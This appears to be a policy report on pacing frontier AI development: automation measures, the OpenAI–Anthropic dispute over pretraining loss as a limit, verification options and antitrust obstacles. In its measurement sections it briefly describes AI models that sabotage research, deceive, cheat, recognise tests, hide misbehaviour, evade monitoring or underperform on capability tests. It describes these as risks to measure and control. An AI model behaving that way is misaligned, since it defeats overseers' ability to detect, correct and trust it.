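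Automation makes a breach harder to detect because fewer people need to know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 99% with 100 people, 40% with ten, and 14% with three. Real colleagues influence one another, so the exact numbers are only illustrative, but a secret project with three people and a thousand AI agents is clearly safer from whistleblowers than one with a hundred researchers.

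AI agents leave better records than people. Chan and colleagues point out that agents produce detailed logs, and that a firm can monitor agents continuously, which human staff would never accept. Automated research could therefore be easier to inspect than human research, if the inspector gets the complete logs and the firm can't edit them first.

### Fourteen measures of automation

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan and colleagues, proposes 14 measures of how much research AI does, how fast AI is improving and whether people can still oversee the work. The gaps listed for the first four measures in the table come from the paper, and most of the others are inferences from what each measure counts.

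| Measure | What it tracks | Who would collect it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on research tasks | Whether AI could do the work | Developers, outside evaluators | Vague, long projects |
| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | Whether people still add anything | Developers, outside researchers | Trends, because human participants differ |
| Staged sabotage | How often safeguards catch an AI told to subvert research | Developers | Whether AI would try it unprompted |
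| Misalignment tests | Tendency to deceive, sabotage or cheat | Developers, outside evaluators | Bad behaviour by models that recognise a test |
| Compute efficiency | Fall in the compute needed for a fixed score | Developers, outside researchers | How much of the gain AI caused |
| Staff surveys | AI use and felt productivity | Developers, with surveys from outsiders | Errors in people's own estimates |
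| AI in high-stakes decisions | AI's part in choosing research, training runs and releases | Developers, reporting to governments | Approval without real thought |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity, including oversight | Developers, with outside software | How carefully people review |
| Defects in AI's work | Faults at each level of human review | Developers | Faults that nobody finds |
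| Subversion incidents | Real attempts to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Developers, reporting to governments | Successful concealment |
| Headcount and performance | Number, seniority and spread of researchers | Developers, outsiders using public sources | Why the numbers changed |
| Division of compute | Compute for each research activity | Developers, reporting to governments, and outside estimators | Cheap experiments with large results |
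| Capital share | Compute as a share of research spending | Developers, reporting to governments | Whether chip prices or pay caused a change |
| Permission lists | What AI may do without approval | Developers | Whether staff follow the list |

Chan and colleagues designed these measures to be read together. The capital share may rise only because chips have become more expensive. If researchers also spend less time on experiments and agents get permission to start larger ones, automation is a better explanation. The division of compute would probably be the most useful measure for checking whether a developer had slowed down. If a firm said it had stopped using agents for capabilities research but its compute for internal agents kept growing, it would have to explain why.

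Developers would collect nearly all of this evidence themselves, and much of it is commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers report it to governments in confidence, possibly with only industry totals made public. Totals would protect secrets but make cheating hard to trace. If one of four equal firms raised its research compute by 40%, the published total would rise by 10%, and the other three could not tell which firm was responsible. The government would need each firm's figures and the authority to act on them.

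### Where OpenAI and Anthropic agree, and where they don't

On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure that developers could share. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues for tracking how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns from a huge body of data. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model chooses among for each next piece of text. Its logarithm is the pretraining loss, and a lower value of either means better prediction.

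OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training data. Their loss on this code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At a loss of about 0.76, OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems that its researchers had long cared about. If the losses were calculated with natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the models that began solving these problems. Pachocki expects that a similar burst of discoveries in training methods could come as early as 2027.

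Under the proposal, developers would adopt the same limits, based on loss and other measurements, and wouldn't cross a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. For example, they might first need a better method than reading a model's written reasoning. Altman and Brockman later described a ceiling that would rise as safety improved. Pachocki accepts that publishing the figures tells competitors where OpenAI stands, but thinks shared safety standards are urgent enough to justify it.

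*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that the published loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation, but no outsider can rule it out without access to the test.

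Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve. He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but gives three reasons why loss makes a poor limit.

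The main limitation of loss as a measure is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists Kaplan's scores for four OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
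| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan's second objection is that a firm could make its loss look worse without weakening the model, for instance by changing how it trains. He thinks this would cost almost nothing, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). His third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Anthropic also raised the problem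 that developers could use the time spent waiting at a limit to find better training methods.

Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures would work alongside Amodei's waiting period and evaluators inside each company. The Rupture Brief points out that neither of OpenAI's essays provides for outside checks.

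The two companies disagree less than this suggests, since Pachocki never proposed using loss alone. Kaplan's figures are still a very good argument against making loss the main limit. But Anthropic's alternative has weaknesses too. A firm can make a model underperform on a capability test, and there is no agreed measure of how much AI speeds up research. With four measures, developers would also have to agree on which one determines when they must stop.

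Each company measures loss on its own private code, so a loss of 0.80 at OpenAI can't be compared directly with 0.80 at Anthropic. Kaplan thinks only the slopes can be compared, and even those depend on the test. Evaluators inside each company could partly fix this by running the same secret text through every firm's models and measuring loss per character, since models divide up text differently. On 8 December, Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026) reported that the companies were sharing data but still disagreed about how to measure progress and when to slow down.

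### What the Institute for Progress recommends

IFP treats pacing as a conditional policy. The government would first work out which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a developer crossed one, it would get incentives to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving customers, making models safer or helping society withstand misuse. AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

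IFP isn't sure that automation will cause a dangerous acceleration, so it looks for measures that would be worth having anyway. It makes 23 recommendations, several of which would help outsiders to tell whether a developer had slowed down:

- **Information from developers.** Companies would publish data on how far they have automated research. Congress would require them to report incidents and explain how they manage the risks, and would protect whistleblowers.
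- **A stronger government institute.** The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would get at least $84 million a year and could advise senior officials directly.
- **Verification technology.** CAISI and industry would lead a consortium to build test sites for AI hardware, run prize competitions and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre.
- **Monitoring from outside.** Intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor computing power without another country's cooperation, and the Commerce Department would keep track of where American chips are sold.

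The United States and China already have an official dialogue on AI. IFP proposes using it to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways of checking compliance. IFP doesn't ask either country to agree to a slowdown yet. It also proposes that countries with national AI institutes work together on guidelines and verification.

IFP also wants tighter controls on chips and the machines that make them, to give the United States more time and leverage. China may be reluctant to open its data centres to a country that is trying to limit its computing power. But relaxing those controls is one of the few things the United States could offer in return for access. Lifland and colleagues would start with limits in the United States. They think these would also slow China down, because Chinese firms would have weaker American models to imitate and fewer good algorithms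 to steal.

### Who could check, and how soon would they notice?

Rivals find it easier to hold back if they would learn quickly that someone had cheated. The last column of the table gives rough estimates of how long it might take them to find out.

| Who checks | What they could see | Readiness in December 2026 | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers themselves | Whatever they choose to measure | Already reporting, each on its own tests | Months, or never if they lie |
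| Outside auditors | Staff, records and unreleased models | Started at Anthropic, promised by OpenAI | Days or weeks |
| Government inspectors | The same, with legal power to demand it | CAISI tests some models but has no such power | Days or weeks, once a law exists |
| Technical checks on chips | How much computing is happening, and perhaps what kind | Prototypes and proposals | Possibly hours |

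Self-reporting helps show trends, but a firm that breaks an agreement is unlikely to report it. Even an accidental breach could go unnoticed until the next report. If firms reported every 90 days, a breach at a random time would occur an average of 45 days before the next report.

Outside auditors could shorten the delay soonest, if they can see models during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version couldn't have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which began much earlier. Developers can also keep models in-house for months. Kaplan's charts include three Anthropic models, from August, September and November, that the company still hadn't released in early December. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model available to customers.

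Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators working inside a developer may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if the developer ignores their findings. To verify a slowdown, they would need live records of what the chips are doing. OpenAI already has part of what this requires. According to InfoQ, its central "Control Room" system tracks the jobs that OpenAI's models run in the research environment and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds. If evaluators could read those records directly, they wouldn't have to wait for the company to prepare a report. They would also need permission to tell rivals that a breach had occurred, even if they couldn't reveal the details.

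Government inspectors could do the same work at firms that never volunteered, and a firm couldn't end the inspections when they became inconvenient. But an agency would have to compete with the developers to hire people who understand frontier research.

Checks built into chips could be the fastest method, because they could report continuously and wouldn't depend on anyone inside the firm speaking up. They would be most valuable between countries that won't accept each other's inspectors. They still need a lot of work, and IFP has called for test sites and a first verifiable data centre. It would also be hard to use them to tell a safety experiment from a capabilities experiment when both use the same chips in the same way, so someone would still have to read the research.

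## Does competition law allow rivals to agree on a slower pace?

Developers might break the law by agreeing to slow down, even if they could check each other's compliance. In the United States, an agreement between competitors to limit what they produce is usually illegal, and a joint slowdown could count as one. Developers have much more freedom to share safety research, and they can slow down without that legal risk if a law requires it.

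### What the law prohibits

The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements between firms "in restraint of trade". *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes two main ways courts apply it. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output are usually illegal per se, meaning a court condemns them without examining their effects. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

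Four bakeries that agree to bake 20% less bread can't defend themselves by showing that the price of bread hardly changed. But if they jointly pay for a laboratory that tests flour for poisons, a court would consider the laboratory's benefits to competition and any harm it does.

An agreement to pause training or delay releases looks more like an agreement among bakers to bake less bread. Courts sometimes apply the rule of reason to output limits if the type of arrangement is new to them, or if the product couldn't exist without some cooperation. Sports teams, for example, have to agree on the rules of the game. Developers could argue that safety pauses are new to the courts, but they would have a harder time arguing that their product requires cooperation, because they already sell AI without any such agreement.

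The legal risk depends on how a pause comes about. Felstead examines four versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers pause work on similar models when one model fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

| How the pause comes about | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure | Low | There is no agreement |
| Developers sign a contract with one another | High | They agree to limit research and supply |
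| Each developer signs separately with the same auditor, and promises to pause if anyone's model fails | Uncertain | One firm's failure restricts another's output, but an independent auditor and fixed tests help the firms' case |
| A law requires the pause | None | Complying with the law doesn't violate Section 1 |

In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms can stop because each sees the other stop, without exchanging promises. That should be legal, because courts don't treat rivals as conspirators merely for watching and responding to one another. But two firms in a stag hunt would trust each other more easily if they could talk first, and talking could turn their separate decisions into an agreement. The law therefore makes restraint hardest for firms that can't observe each other well.

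OpenAI once promised to stop competing with a safer rival and start assisting it. OpenAI could have stopped competing on its own, but it could hardly have assisted a rival without that rival's consent. Felstead thinks an agreement between the two might have been an illegal restriction on output.

### Why a safety purpose may not excuse an agreement

A professional society of American engineers once banned its members from competing on price for a project, arguing that low bids would lead to careless work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). Under the rule of reason, a firm can argue that an agreement helps competition, but not that competition itself is too dangerous.

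Developers who want to slow down because of "intense competitive pressure" make an argument much like the engineers'. They could instead argue that safety is part of a product's quality, so an agreement on safety gives customers something better. That argument works fairly well for a shared test that every model must pass before release, but less well for a limit on internal research, because the limit would mainly protect people who may never buy the product.

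### Sharing findings and agreeing on speed

Felstead thinks most joint safety work is unlikely to cause serious legal trouble. Developers can test each other's models, report incidents to one another and build models together for safety experiments. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. None of this requires a firm to produce less or improve its products more slowly.

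The legal risk increases if firms that agree to slow down also learn each other's prices, customers or release dates, because they could use this information to coordinate without a formal agreement. Even access to an unreleased model might reveal what a rival is about to sell. Yet a firm can't verify that its rival has slowed down without knowing how strong the rival's unreleased models are. An outside evaluator who reported only breaches would protect the firms' commercial secrets, but the limit itself could still be illegal.

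The European Union exempts some joint research and development from its competition rules. According to the regulation that Felstead quotes, customers can generally expect such research to bring better products, lower prices or quicker launches. This reasoning supports shared safety research more than an agreed pause, which would delay launches. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report on them. Because the law sets these minimum standards, developers don't have to negotiate them with one another.

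### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slower pace, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs come from Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country and are asking for three times their losses and a court order against the alleged agreement.

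Stan (*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026) notes that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, and Levine (*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, 2026) lists the main ones. Musk, Altman and Hassabis all welcomed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared, and Altman committed OpenAI to the plan's first step. Two days later, Altman said AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be". The plaintiffs also cite the July letter, a working group that they say had met regularly since July, and OpenAI's confirmation that it had been cooperating with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

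This is good evidence that the four leaders held similar opinions, but weaker evidence of an agreement. None of the quoted replies specifies a speed, a date or a penalty for going too fast. Altman agreed to admit outside evaluators, which doesn't limit output. The working group gave the companies a better opportunity to strike a deal than the public posts did, so records of its meetings could matter more. The case against SpaceXAI looks weakest, because the July letter and the confirmed cooperation involved only the other three companies.

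OpenAI and Anthropic have since said that they held back training, which could help the plaintiffs because a court might see it as carrying out an agreement. A company could answer that it paused for its own reasons, such as a security failure, and would have done so whatever its rivals did.

The plaintiffs also have to show that they lost something. They say they pay the same price for models that improve more slowly, which they call a "quality-adjusted overcharge". Suppose the slowdown makes a $20 monthly subscription worth $19. Each subscriber then loses $12 a year, and ten million subscribers lose $120 million, which a court would triple to $360 million. The $19 figure is hard to estimate because nobody knows how good the models would otherwise have been. The plaintiffs concede that the slowdown had not yet affected the products when they sued, and both Anthropic and OpenAI released new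 flagship models two months later.

As of 3 October, the companies had received the complaint but not answered it, and no court had tested the allegations or allowed the plaintiffs to represent other subscribers. The companies' answers were due on 14 and 15 October, and the first case conference is scheduled for 23 December.

The plaintiffs don't oppose regulating AI, or even a request for an exemption from competition law, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety. Rowley and Amodei therefore agree that AI is dangerous but disagree about whether companies should be able to set the limits themselves.

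### Amodei's request for a waiver

Amodei expected this legal problem. In his September essay, he asked the government to mediate talks between developers "or at least enable" them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver.

Altman and Amodei can both be right, because they were talking about different things. Developers can already do much of the safety work that Altman had in mind, while the limits on progress that Amodei proposed carry much more legal risk. Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, supports Altman's point in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, arguing that existing law leaves developers more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. A waiver for conversations might not be enough for Amodei's purposes, since it wouldn't necessarily protect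 a speed limit that the companies agreed on in them.

An antitrust exemption for AI companies had some support in Congress. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. The Trump administration was more hostile. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both more regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. By October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which is much more than a waiver for safety conversations.

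### Four ways to reduce the legal risk

Guidance from regulators would be the quickest option. The Justice Department and the FTC could publish a statement of which kinds of cooperation they consider lawful, and revise it as AI changes. But a new administration could reverse the guidance, and customers could still sue.

In December 2024, the two agencies withdrew the general guidelines on cooperation between competitors that had been in place since 2000. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) complained that the agencies had offered no replacement and asked for guidance on AI safety in particular. The agencies are now working on new guidelines, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Reviving the old guidelines wouldn't help the leading developers much. Under them, the agencies presumed that a collaboration was lawful if the partners together had no more than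 20% of the market, or if at least three independent research efforts could compete with theirs. A pact among all the leading developers would probably fail both tests.

**Advance review of a specific plan** would give firms a more definite answer. They would describe the plan to the Justice Department, which would say that it didn't currently intend to sue, say that it would sue, or decline to answer. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning seems well suited to this, since its proposed tasks are fairly concrete. However, a favourable reply doesn't bind the department forever, and private plaintiffs could still sue. Firms might also fear drawing attention to themselves without getting a clear answer.

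**A narrow exemption passed by Congress** would last longer and could also protect firms from private suits. One of the two existing laws Felstead suggests as models is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees that courts will judge joint research and standard-setting under the rule of reason. Firms that notify the government can limit damages to the actual loss, which would be $120 million instead of $360 million in the earlier example. But the law doesn't cover agreements that restrict the supply of a product. Felstead would add an exception for pauses that respond to a specific risk, have a time limit and are open to review.

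The other model is a 2015 law that lets companies exchange information about cyberattacks. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for sharing information or assistance to reduce the risks of frontier models. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) also supports a bill to protect cooperation on AI security. Such an exemption would help firms warn each other about a dangerous model, but it might not cover an agreement to develop models more slowly. Any exemption would also have to pass a divided Congress, and its rules might soon go out of date.

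**A government requirement** would remove the legal risk of complying and bind developers that never volunteered. It would also let elected officials, rather than companies, choose the limit. However, officials would have to decide how fast AI should advance with less information than the developers have, and the present administration doesn't want to make that decision. Felstead also mentions the Defense Production Act, which allows the president to arrange voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives those companies some protection from competition law. Using the Act could avoid the need for a new statute, but would still require the president's support.

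### A cartel or a restraint the public wants?

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of competition lawyers and scholars whether an agreement to slow AI for safety needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Several suggested advance review. At least one was open to an exemption, fearing a "slippery slope" if companies coordinated without clear rules. The Chamber doesn't name the respondents or say how many there were, so their arguments are more useful than the balance of opinion.

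One respondent pointed out that industries have long used safety to justify standards that hurt competition. The leading AI developers have an obvious opportunity to do the same, since a joint slowdown could save them money and shared standards could burden smaller rivals. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse". Without that law, the public would have to trust the companies' account of why they had stopped competing.

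One argument for an exemption is that competition law mainly protects people as customers. A subscriber may lose a dollar a month from a slowdown, but a disaster could kill people who have never used a chatbot. If the developers are in a race that makes everyone less safe, more competition makes the problem worse. An exemption could also give them a contract that a court would enforce, which they now lack. That would partly answer Amodei's objection in January that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach, at least among American companies.

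An exemption from competition law would let companies agree to slow down, but they would still choose by how much. In the racing models, firms count their own losses from a disaster and ignore everyone else's, so their agreement might still allow too much danger. They might also hold back useful products that carry little risk, because slower competition is cheaper for them. A government limit is better on both counts if officials are competent and willing to act.

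If the only choice is between an imperfect private agreement and none, the case for a narrow exemption is stronger, especially if its terms are public, it expires unless Congress renews it, and outsiders can challenge abuses. The Law Reform Institute's proposal would provide part of this protection by letting the Justice Department and the FTC ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct even when the exemption shielded the companies from other claims.
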